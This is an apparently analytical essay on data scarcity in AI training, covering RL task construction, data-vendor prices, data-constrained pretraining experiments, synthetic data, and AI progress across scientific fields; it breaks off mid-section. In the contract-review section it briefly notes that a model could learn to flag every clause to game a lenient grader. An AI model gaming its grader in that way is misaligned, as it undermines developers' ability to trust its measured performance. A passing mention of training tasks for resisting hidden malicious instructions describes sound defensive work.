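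Villalobos and colleagues admit that their definition of data quality is vague. They call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance, but they don't say on which tasks. The stock of data might contain far more than a model needs to learn to write a good film review, but almost nothing that would teach it to run a chemical plant.

### Turning expert work into a graded task

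For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks more than text. A usable task has a starting state, tools, a clear goal and a reliable grader. Programming, the exception that Reed pointed out, has all four. A project's history contains the code from before a bug was fixed, the tools are ordinary software, the bug report describes the goal, and the project's tests can check the repair.

Law is more typical. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a US government catalogue of what people do in their jobs, which lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting and reviewing contracts. Suppose a company wants to train a model to review a supplier's contract on behalf of a client. A law firm may have thousands of finished contracts, but someone would still have to do most of the following work:

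1. Reconstruct the starting state. The finished contract shows how the job ended. The model needs the supplier's first draft, the client's earlier contracts and some idea of what the client was worried about. If the client explained that in a phone call, a lawyer has to write it down or make something up.
2. Supply the tools. The model needs a document editor, a filing system and perhaps a legal database. It may attempt the job dozens of times in one training run, so engineers have to build copies of these programs that it can't damage.
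3. State the goal. "Review this contract" is too vague to grade. Asking the model to mark every clause that could cost the client more than a million dollars, and to propose a replacement, is much clearer. But it also does some of the model's thinking for it, since a good lawyer knows which clauses to worry about without a list.
4. Write the grader. A computer can't simply test whether a clause is well drafted, so a lawyer writes a list of points and another AI model scores the answer against it. The list has to penalise false alarms, or the model will learn to mark every clause.
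5. Try it out. A second lawyer attempts the task without seeing the solution, to make sure it is possible. The developer then checks that the model succeeds sometimes but not always.

Even then, the grader only measures whether the model agrees with the lawyer who wrote the list. The real test of a contract comes when the two sides dispute what a clause meant, for example after the supplier goes bankrupt six years later. Most contracts never reach such a dispute, and those that do reach it too late to give feedback during a training run.

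Other tasks in the catalogue are even harder to train a model on. Lawyers also predict how cases will turn out, and a developer could grade a model's predictions against court decisions. But a single decision is a noisy signal, cases that settle don't produce one, and the model may have read about famous cases during pre-training. Practice at presenting evidence requires a courtroom, and practice at supervising requires assistants to supervise. A developer could simulate these with other AI models, but the model being trained would then learn to persuade a simulated judge rather than a real one.

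Recording experts at work and training on the recordings would be cheaper. But according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, such recordings are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods. For example, a video of a lawyer reading a contract shows where she stopped scrolling but not why. Reed told Transformer that even if every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of footage to begin, and the first attempt wouldn't work. This is a guess about a method nobody has tried at that scale, but it fits the contract example, where the video misses much of what matters.

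Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, adds that professional work requires knowing both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it. Foody runs Mercor, which sells data on both, so he has an incentive to stress how much is missing, but the point still seems right. A supermarket and a start-up may want opposite things from the same supply contract, and a model can't learn from a textbook which client it is working for.

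### Who makes the tasks, and for how much

Some AI companies build tasks themselves, partly to keep their training plans secret. They also buy from specialised start-ups and older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. One founder told Barber and Denain that the older suppliers mainly offer people, since they can staff a new project faster than a customer could hire. Software companies are also natural partners because they know the quirks of their own products.

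Mercor has grown especially fast. In November 2026 Foody announced an investment that valued it at $20 billion, and said its network had more than five million experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent from a year earlier. About 91 percent came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

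There is no good figure for the whole market. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. Estimates for training environments alone vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a report that in September 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The venture capital firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. The first figure is for spending that was only discussed, and the second leaves out other suppliers and anything Anthropic builds itself, but the gap is still too wide to rely on either.

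SemiAnalysis reports that a working copy of a website for training AI costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the office messaging program. Most individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though very complex programming tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Exclusive access to a task or environment costs four to five times as much.

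Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that companies should pay more for reinforcement learning (RL) tasks. They expected a model to produce about 500,000 tokens per attempt at a task by the summer of 2026. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts in one training run would cost $480, and five runs would cost $2,400. In their view, it would be silly to save a few hundred dollars on a task and then spend $2,400 training on a bad one. They predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

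Their company, Mechanize, makes such tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They also value computing at the price customers pay for it, which is fair if all that computing could have been sold but too high if some of the chips would have stood idle. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported lower prices than the forecast, though they spoke before the year ended. Still, the basic argument holds as long as computing and good tasks are hard to substitute for each other.

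### The bill for one occupation

These prices give a rough cost for covering the work of lawyers. Suppose a developer wants 200 graded tasks for each of the catalogue's 22 items, or 4,400 in all, and needs copies of ten programs.

| Item | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 tasks at $200 or $2,000 | $0.9 million | $8.8 million |
| Ten program copies at $20,000 or $300,000 | $0.2 million | $3.0 million |
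| Total for data | $1.1 million | $11.8 million |
| Computing at $2,400 per task | $10.6 million | $10.6 million |

If two-thirds of the money for tasks goes to lawyers, as it does at Mercor, the high price covers about ten hours of work per task at $130 an hour. The whole set would then be a year's work for 25 lawyers, which a large AI company could easily afford.

The weakest assumption is the number of tasks. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many it takes to make a model competent at a profession, and 200 for "advise clients" could be far too few. Each better model also needs a harder set of tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

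The data needed to repeat the exercise for all 923 occupations in the catalogue would cost between $1 billion and $11 billion. It would be less useful than that sounds, because many of those occupations consist mostly of physical work. Mercor looked at 29 benchmarks, which are used to test AI models rather than train them, and found that they covered at least one task in only 208 occupations. They covered lawyers' work heavily but had almost nothing on legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models had already mastered, so the true coverage is higher. The pattern of coverage could easily reflect where customers have seen the most money so far.

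Even $11 billion is small compared with spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. All AI developers together paid Mercor about $560 million in the previous six months. The real gap between spending on computing and on data is smaller, because some of Anthropic's computing serves customers and companies also use their own staff and chips to produce data. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that companies spent far more on computing than on data, and said it would expect the reverse if data became a bottleneck. Spending had not reversed by late 2026, so by that test data was not yet a bottleneck.

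The test assumes that companies can buy more good data when they want it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as their main constraint: they found experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them. A company in that position can't sell more just because its customers have more to spend. But if the shortage of good data were severe, customers would probably have bid the price of an ordinary task well above $2,000, which is about what they spend on computing to train on it.

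Very good experts are scarcer. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading developers, told Transformer about its work on tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. These tasks have to be written by people who are excellent at attacking AI systems, and there are few of them to hire. McIntyre warned that trying to go too fast would just produce "slop". The same could happen in law. An ordinary lawyer can write tasks for a model that still misses obvious problems in a contract. Once the model catches those, the next tasks have to come from lawyers who can spot what most others miss, and it takes decades of practice to become that good.

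## Training experiments with limited data

A developer that can't buy more good data can try to train a better model on the data it has. Researchers study this by training the best model they can on a small, fixed set of text, often 100 or 200 million tokens. They judge the model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. To compare a new method with an older one, they work out how much more text the older one would need to reach the same loss. If it would need five times as much, the new method is five times as data-efficient.

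### Reading the same text again

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published what people now call the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained with it. It is the source of the 20 tokens per weight in Villalobos and colleagues' second projection, and it comes from a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. E is the part of text that no model could predict, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. If D stays fixed, the last term never shrinks, however large the model becomes. A fixed amount of data therefore limits how well a model can predict text, much as scarce experiments limit progress in the economists' models. But the formula assumes that every token is new.

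Muennighoff and colleagues tried repeating the text in 2023. They found that up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as four times as much fresh text, after which the benefit faded. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, restate their formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(k−1)/R))

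Here U is the number of different tokens, k is the number of passes over them, and R is a constant of about 15. Four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

A model trained on the same text for many passes can start memorising it and get worse at predicting anything else. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 to 361 million weights for up to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about four or five passes. At 300 tokens per weight, that took about ten passes. In about a quarter of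 the runs they could check, the model ended up worse than if it had stopped after one pass.

This is fairly good news for companies that overtrain small models, since those models tolerate more repetition, but worse news for a company that has used up the available text and wants a bigger model. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. But they also kept the rest of the training method fixed, and the method matters a lot.

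### Buying data efficiency with computing

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the standard method, training for too many passes over the data or using too many weights made the models worse. The largest model did worse than one less than half its size.

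The first remedy Kim and colleagues tried was much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones. Kim and colleagues estimate that the best possible loss fell from 3.75 to 3.43, and that the standard method would need 2.3 times as much text to match it.

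Their second remedy was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. Three models with 300 million weights each together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size, possibly because each model learns different useful patterns in the text. Combining both remedies gave an estimated best loss of 3.17 and a data efficiency of 5.17.

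That last figure is for infinitely many models of infinite size. The best group they trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard method. Their experiments used up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves suggest that the gain persists with more text, but Llama 3's training set was nearly 10,000 times larger than their largest. Even if the full fivefold gain held at that size, it would delay the text limit by just under two years at the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues found.

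Running a group of models takes a lot of computing power, so Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model on text written by a group of eight. The small model kept 83 percent of the group's advantage. In another test, they gave an existing 3-billion-weight model extra training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored higher together than one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain. About half of the improvement over the original settings at 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, before any averaging across copies, so the original method probably wasted much of its data.

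Q Labs, a research company, turned the problem into a public contest called Slowrun. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), its rules fix the text at 100 million tokens and leave computing essentially unlimited. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026), a group of models, each with 1.8 billion weights, together matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. By June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues had raised the gain to 12.9 times in *q0* (2026). They saved many copies of the model along a few long training runs, which takes less computing than training each from scratch. Each copy also learned from the predictions of the one before it.

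The gains require a lot of computing. Mandal and colleagues compare their method with a group of models that made 256 passes in total, or 25.6 billion tokens of training. That takes about 26 times as much computing as training a single model of the same size on one pass through a billion fresh tokens. Kim and colleagues say that computing for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, so a 26-fold increase is a little over two years' growth. The extra computing could be worthwhile for a company with no more text to buy, but the returns diminish quickly. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the new method's data efficiency only from about 12 to 12.9.

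These models are also very weak. Mandal and colleagues' best group of models correctly answered 49 percent of a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right. Nobody has shown publicly that the same methods would help a leading model as much.

More chips may not be enough either. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers models with 153 million to 1.5 billion weights, trained on 0.33 billion to 3 billion tokens. Reaching the lowest loss can require a huge number of small updates to the weights, and each update has to wait for the one before. In that case, a company with a deadline would have to accept a somewhat worse model, however many chips it owned.

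### Why diffusion models seemed to need less text

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model is given a passage with a random share of its tokens hidden, and learns to fill them in from the text on both sides. Because different tokens are hidden each time, every pass through the same text gives the model a slightly different prediction task.

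This seemed to make a large difference in experiments from 2025. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion weights, on 25 to 100 million tokens for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models performed best after 50 passes and the diffusion models after 500. For the diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for about 100 passes. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a billion-weight diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion tokens did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion weights, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one.

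Both groups gave the ordinary models the usual weak weight decay, which Kim and colleagues had found to be far too low for repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, therefore ran the comparison with both settings. These are their losses for models with 257 million weights and 100 million tokens of text:

| Type of model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
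|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage over the ordinary model disappears when both are trained with strong weight decay. The ordinary model then looks slightly better, but the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the two are about equal. Xu and colleagues found the same with models of 140 million and 664 million weights.

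Hiding words seems to help a little on its own. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the benefit to the hidden words, because an ordinary training objective with the same words hidden gave nearly identical results. Ni and colleagues had added noise to ordinary models but could not close the gap, perhaps because their weight decay was weak. When Xu and colleagues added hidden-word exercises to ordinary training with strong weight decay, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, which is useful but much less than threefold.

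Data-efficiency figures depend heavily on the method chosen for comparison. If nobody had tuned that method for scarce data, a "tenfold" gain over it may partly reflect how poorly it performed.

Xu and colleagues also found that a data shortage hurts large models more than small ones. In the Chinchilla formula, a shortage hurts models of every size equally, because the formula adds separate terms for weights and data. If the new result holds for leading models, running out of text will do more harm as developers build bigger models.

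### Learning from a child's worth of words

BabyLM, an annual research contest, limits training text to roughly the amount a child hears. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model sees in training, including repeats, to ten times the track's allowance, because they think it implausible that a child learns from hundreds of repetitions of the same sentence. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limits for this year's contest.

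*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest full results. Contestants submitted 32 models. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry for language tasks, a diffusion model, scored 58.4. The previous year's winning method scored 63.0, and a plain copy of the 2019 model GPT-2 scored 55.4. In the 10-million-word track, the best new entry beat the previous year's method, 58.3 to 57.3. A year of competition therefore produced little improvement, although the new limit on repetition probably made the contest harder, and only four teams entered the 100-million-word track.

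One of this year's entries, described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), beats the GPT-2 model on eight of nine tests. It also has the top score in its track on a test of basic world knowledge, 59.5, though guessing would get about 50.

Models seem to be able to learn grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Some of the 2025 entries chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about as reliably as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but they did much worse than people on tasks that need broader understanding. Askari and colleagues, who won a prize at the same workshop, found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when an answer is unhelpful or irrelevant.

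The models also couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt, as larger models can. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times the contest's limit. With current methods, some abilities may require a minimum amount of training text, so lowering average loss on a small dataset might not help models develop them.

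### Training on a model's own output

Models can write new text far faster than people, which makes synthetic data an appealing response to data scarcity. It got a poor reputation from early experiments, in which models trained only on other models' writing tended to get worse with each generation.

When models train on other models' output, rare information is lost first. Suppose one web page in a thousand mentions an uncommon disease, and a model learns to mention it exactly that often. If a second model trains on a thousand pages written by the first, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. If that happens, the second model will never write about the disease, and neither will any model trained on its output. Mistakes also accumulate, because each model copies the previous one's errors and adds a few more.

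Keeping the original pages in the training data largely prevents this, because the next model can still learn from the page about the disease however many synthetic pages the developer adds. Kim and colleagues tested this by having a 300-million-weight model write text, then training a new model of the same size on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model performed better than the first, with a lower loss of about 3.43 compared with 3.57.

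This is possible even though the teacher learned only from the original text, because its predictions contain more information than any single sentence does. A sentence might end with the cat sleeping on the sofa, while the teacher gives a probability for every word that could have come last, including "bed" and "windowsill". Those probabilities combine what it learned from thousands of similar sentences. Mandal and colleagues make a similar argument for why each of their models could learn from the one before, though they trained each model directly on the previous model's probabilities, not on generated text.

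Synthetic data of this kind lets a model learn more from the existing text, but it can't add facts that the text lacks. If the text doesn't describe how a particular factory restarts its furnace, a model won't learn the procedure from a million synthetic pages about furnaces.

Tasks with a reliable check are safer because the check adds information from outside the model. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of programming problems, and the developer keeps only the programs that pass their tests. If the tests are always right, all of the new training data is correct, even though four-fifths of the model's attempts were wrong. If 5 percent of the wrong programs also pass, about 83 percent of the programs kept are correct. On harder problems, where the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, the same error rate would mean that only about 17 percent of the programs kept were correct.

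A check therefore has to become more reliable as the problems get harder. Proof checkers in mathematics almost never accept a bad argument, but the grader for the contract task in the previous section would let through far more mistakes. Even with a perfect check, developers need a good supply of varied problems, because the check keeps only those the model can already solve at least sometimes, and these may all be of one kind.

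It can also be hard to predict which synthetic data will help. *State of play of AI progress*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes a small set of synthetic instructions that unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. It calls this a lucky find and says developers probably can't produce such gains on demand.

### Success or failure as the only feedback

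Reinforcement learning needs few written examples, but it makes poor use of each attempt. If the grader reports only success or failure, a model that succeeds with probability p gets on average

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information from an attempt. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the model nearly always fails, another failure tells the developer almost nothing. The table uses 64 attempts at each task, the number in Erdil and colleagues' cost estimate.

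| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits from 64 attempts | Chance that all 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 64 | almost none |
| 10% | 0.47 | 30 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 9 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.7 | 94% |

This helps explain why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum success rate. At a success rate of 2 percent, the model learns nothing from about a quarter of the tasks. At 0.1 percent, it learns nothing from nearly all of them, but the developer still pays for the computing.

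An attempt of 500,000 tokens, the length Erdil and colleagues expected, gives at most one bit of feedback, while pre-training gives feedback on every token. A model with a loss of 3.43 is about 2.2 bits per token above the lowest loss Kim and colleagues think possible, so it could learn up to about a million bits from 500,000 tokens of new text. A leading model has much less left to learn from ordinary text, but even at a tenth of a bit per token, it would learn 50,000 bits from the same amount.

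The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning. Most of what a model learns from web text is unrelated to the job the developer wants done, while the one bit from reinforcement learning is about exactly that job. A pre-trained model may also know several ways to tackle the problem already and need only to learn which works. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one approach out of 1,024, but far too few to teach the model a subject it has never read about. This is consistent with Interconnects, which suggests that reinforcement learning suits fields already covered in pre-training and predicts slow progress in entirely new ones, as there has been in robotics.

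More detailed grading would help. If a lawyer's list has 20 points and the model gets a separate mark for each, one attempt can yield up to 20 bits of information. The marks also show which clause the model missed, whereas a single "fail" doesn't show where in half a million tokens the mistake was. But someone has to write the 20 points, which is the expensive part of making the task.

### How fast sample efficiency is improving

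One could measure a trend in sample efficiency by choosing a fixed level of performance and finding the least data that each year's best method needs to reach it, regardless of how much compute it uses. If the amount falls from 10 billion tokens to 5 billion in a year, sample efficiency has doubled. Compute efficiency instead depends on how much compute a method needs to reach a given performance, regardless of how much data it uses.

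Methods that save computing can use text less efficiently, and vice versa. Some models save a lot of computing by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. Ni and colleagues found that when text was scarce, an ordinary model of this kind with 8 billion weights, a billion of them in use at a time, did worse than a billion-weight model that used all its weights for every token. Diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much computing as ordinary models when each is trained on the text once, but they work well when the text is repeated. The Slowrun records also use enormous amounts of computing to save text.

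Most published estimates of "algorithmic progress" measure compute efficiency, and put the gain for language models at about threefold a year. Some of that gain may come from better data. If a company filters its web pages more carefully and its next model matches the old one's performance with half the compute, the improvement looks like a better algorithm. Interconnects argues that data work is the basis of much algorithmic progress, and says AI companies pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that closely resembles popular tests. A model trained on such data will do better on those tests even if the way it learns hasn't improved.

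There seems to be no published series for the sample efficiency of leading models, so any estimate of its rate of improvement has to rely on indirect evidence. One estimate uses the Chinchilla rule, under which the data a model needs grows with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a threefold gain in compute efficiency would go with a 1.73-fold gain in sample efficiency. The gain in sample efficiency would be smaller if part of the threefold gain comes from better data.

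The contest results are less consistent. In BabyLM's larger track, there was no gain between the 2024 winner and the best 2025 entry. Slowrun's gain rose from nothing to tenfold within a few weeks, but mostly by using computing in ways that nobody had tried on so little text. Mandal and colleagues' improvement at the same number of passes was about 1.2-fold in three months, which would be roughly twofold in a year if sustained. Slowrun's text is fixed, so none of this gain comes from better data. A rate between 1.3 and 3 seems reasonable, and 1.73 is a decent middle guess.

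### Comparing models with people

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text. Patel puts the gap at 50,000-fold or more because he compares a person's 200 million tokens with the training data of the largest current models. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the gap is 500,000-fold.

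If sample efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a gap of G takes ln G / ln g years to close:

| Gap | 1.3-fold a year | 1.73-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 50,000 | 41 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 500,000 | 50 years | 24 years | 12 years |

These figures are the number of years until developers could train a model as good as today's best on no more text than one person takes in. If Slowrun's tenfold gain worked for leading models, the figures in the middle column would be about four years lower. The actual difference in tokens between models and people may keep growing, because developers use better methods to build better models and keep adding data.

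The target in the table may be too hard. Today's best models can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese poetry, and no person learns all that from 200 million tokens. Suppose a model knows as much as a thousand people with completely different educations. Together, those people would have taken in 200 billion tokens, which would reduce the gap from a factor of 50,000 to a factor of 50. Closing it would then take about seven years at the middle rate. But breadth can't explain the whole gap, because BabyLM models still understand less than a child even though they are trained on as many words as a child encounters and don't need to learn such a wide range of subjects.

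Children also see, hear and touch things, so counting only words leaves out most of their input, but it isn't clear how much the rest helps them learn language. Children who are born blind learn to talk too. In BabyLM's track for text with pictures, no entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 also did worse than them. Charpentier and colleagues say the image data they supplied may have held contestants back, so the results are weak evidence that pictures don't help, though they do suggest that current methods are bad at using pictures.

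Evolution is harder to account for. Even if Patel is right about the size of the genome, a good learning method might take up very little space in it, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find one. Children would then be born with the kind of method AI researchers are looking for. This gives some reason to think a far more sample-efficient method exists, but little reason to expect researchers to find it soon. The yearly rates in the table would also be a poor guide to how fast the gap will close, since one discovery could close most of it at once.

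The same questions apply to physical skills such as driving. A teenage learner might need about 50 hours at the wheel, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Self-driving companies have recorded many millions of miles, and even ten million would be more than 6,000 times the learner's total. But some of those miles were for testing, not training, and the companies want a driver much safer than a teenager. The teenager has also spent 16 years watching how people and objects move. A fairer experiment would start with a model that had already learned from years of ordinary video, and measure how many hours of driving it needed to pass the same test as the teenager.

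## Why AI has advanced faster in some fields than in others

Driving data is much scarcer than text, and a mistake on the road does more harm than a bad paragraph. Other fields differ just as widely in how much data they have and how easily anyone can test a result. These differences may help explain why AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 but still struggled to predict how a cell responds when a biologist reduces the activity of one gene.

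Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says a scientific problem is suitable for AI if it has far too many possible solutions to try them all, a clear objective to train towards, and enough data, or a simulator that can produce it. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) calls this the Hassabis hypothesis. These criteria leave out how much it costs to test an answer and how long the test takes. The table gives rough figures for both.

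| Field | Standard data | Cost of one test | Time to an answer | AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Papers and textbooks, plus a small library of computer-checked proofs | Very little | Seconds to hours | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Protein structure | About 170,000 structures in one format by 2020 | About $100,000 | Weeks to years | Close to laboratory accuracy for many single proteins |
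| Weather | Decades of uniform global records | Very little, since the instruments are already running | Days | Better hurricane tracks than official forecasts |
| Cell biology | Many data sets, made by different methods in different cells | A laboratory run that destroys the cells | Days to weeks | Modest gains over simple averages |
| Robotics | Large private collections from different kinds of robot | Robot time and often a person's | Minutes | Chores in unfamiliar homes, with many mistakes (2025) |
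| Driving | Private recordings from test fleets | Little per mile, but serious crashes are rare | Seconds for a small error, years for a death rate | Driverless taxis in some cities |

No single factor explains why AI has advanced faster in some fields than in others. Laboratory tests of protein structure were slow and expensive, yet AI did extremely well in that field. Developers can tell within minutes whether a robot has folded a shirt, but progress in robotics has been much slower.

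### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Reading its 17 million lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 590 days, but Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

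A computer check matters even more when a result is surprising. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how quickly the work grows as the tables of numbers get larger, and many researchers expected it to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), an OpenAI system proved that it is 9/4. Without a computer check, experts might have spent months looking for a mistake in the proof.

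Mathematics did not have an especially large data set. Lean's shared library contained roughly two million lines in 2025. At a dozen tokens a line, that is less text than BabyLM's larger track allows. But developers can also train a model on its own proofs, keeping only those that Lean accepts. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, was trained on tens of millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. The models had also learned a lot of ordinary mathematics in pre-training.

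In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guessed in November 2025 that insight and routine labour made up perhaps 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which by Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold speedup. The guess for commercial aviation was 30 percent, which would allow a speedup of 1.4 times, because people still have to build and test the aircraft. Both percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, but the ranking of the two fields looks right a year later.

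Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether its formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. People have to check the statement themselves, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

### Fifty years of measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Duraisamy recalls that finding one shape in a laboratory used to take a whole PhD. Since 1971 researchers have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that anyone can download for free. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures, which would cost about $17 billion to replace at a commonly quoted $100,000 each.

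Researchers had also agreed on how to measure progress. In a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, contestants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so they can't tune their methods to the answers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and scores above about 90 are roughly as accurate as experimental results. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

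Besides the archive, AlphaFold used huge databases of protein sequences from different species. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the protein's shape. DeepMind also trained the final model on an earlier version's predictions for about 350,000 more sequences, which is one of the better examples of useful synthetic data.

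Slow experiments did not stop AI from predicting protein structures, because researchers had already done them. Duraisamy estimates that AlphaFold's data took about 100,000 PhD years to produce, and adds that AlphaFold solved only one problem, predicting a protein's static shape from its sequence. For questions this data doesn't cover, such as how a protein moves as it works, researchers may have to collect new data.

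Weather forecasters had even better records. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. The record has a snapshot every six hours, or about 57,000 in all, each containing about 235 million numbers. Most of those numbers are estimates rather than direct measurements, because there isn't a weather station at every grid point. The European forecasting centre produced them by running a physics simulation of the atmosphere and repeatedly correcting it towards the observations, so the AI models learned from the methods they later outperformed. Duraisamy's colleague Karen Willcox points out that AI forecasting was possible only because of more than 50 years of work on simulators and on combining them with sensor data.

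Hurricanes are a harder case because there are few of them, so DeepMind's hurricane model also learned from records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), found that up to 6 September the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days, but had predicted their strength only as well as those forecasts.

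That difference is roughly what we would expect if data were the constraint. Winds over thousands of kilometres steer a storm, and the global weather record captures them. A storm's strength depends more on its core, which may be only a few grid points wide in that record. But physics-based models have also long had more trouble predicting strength, so some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the problem rather than from the data.

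### Predicting what a cell will do

Biologists can turn down a gene in many cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They call the intervention a perturbation. A computer model that predicted the results well could replace many of these experiments and help researchers choose targets for drugs.

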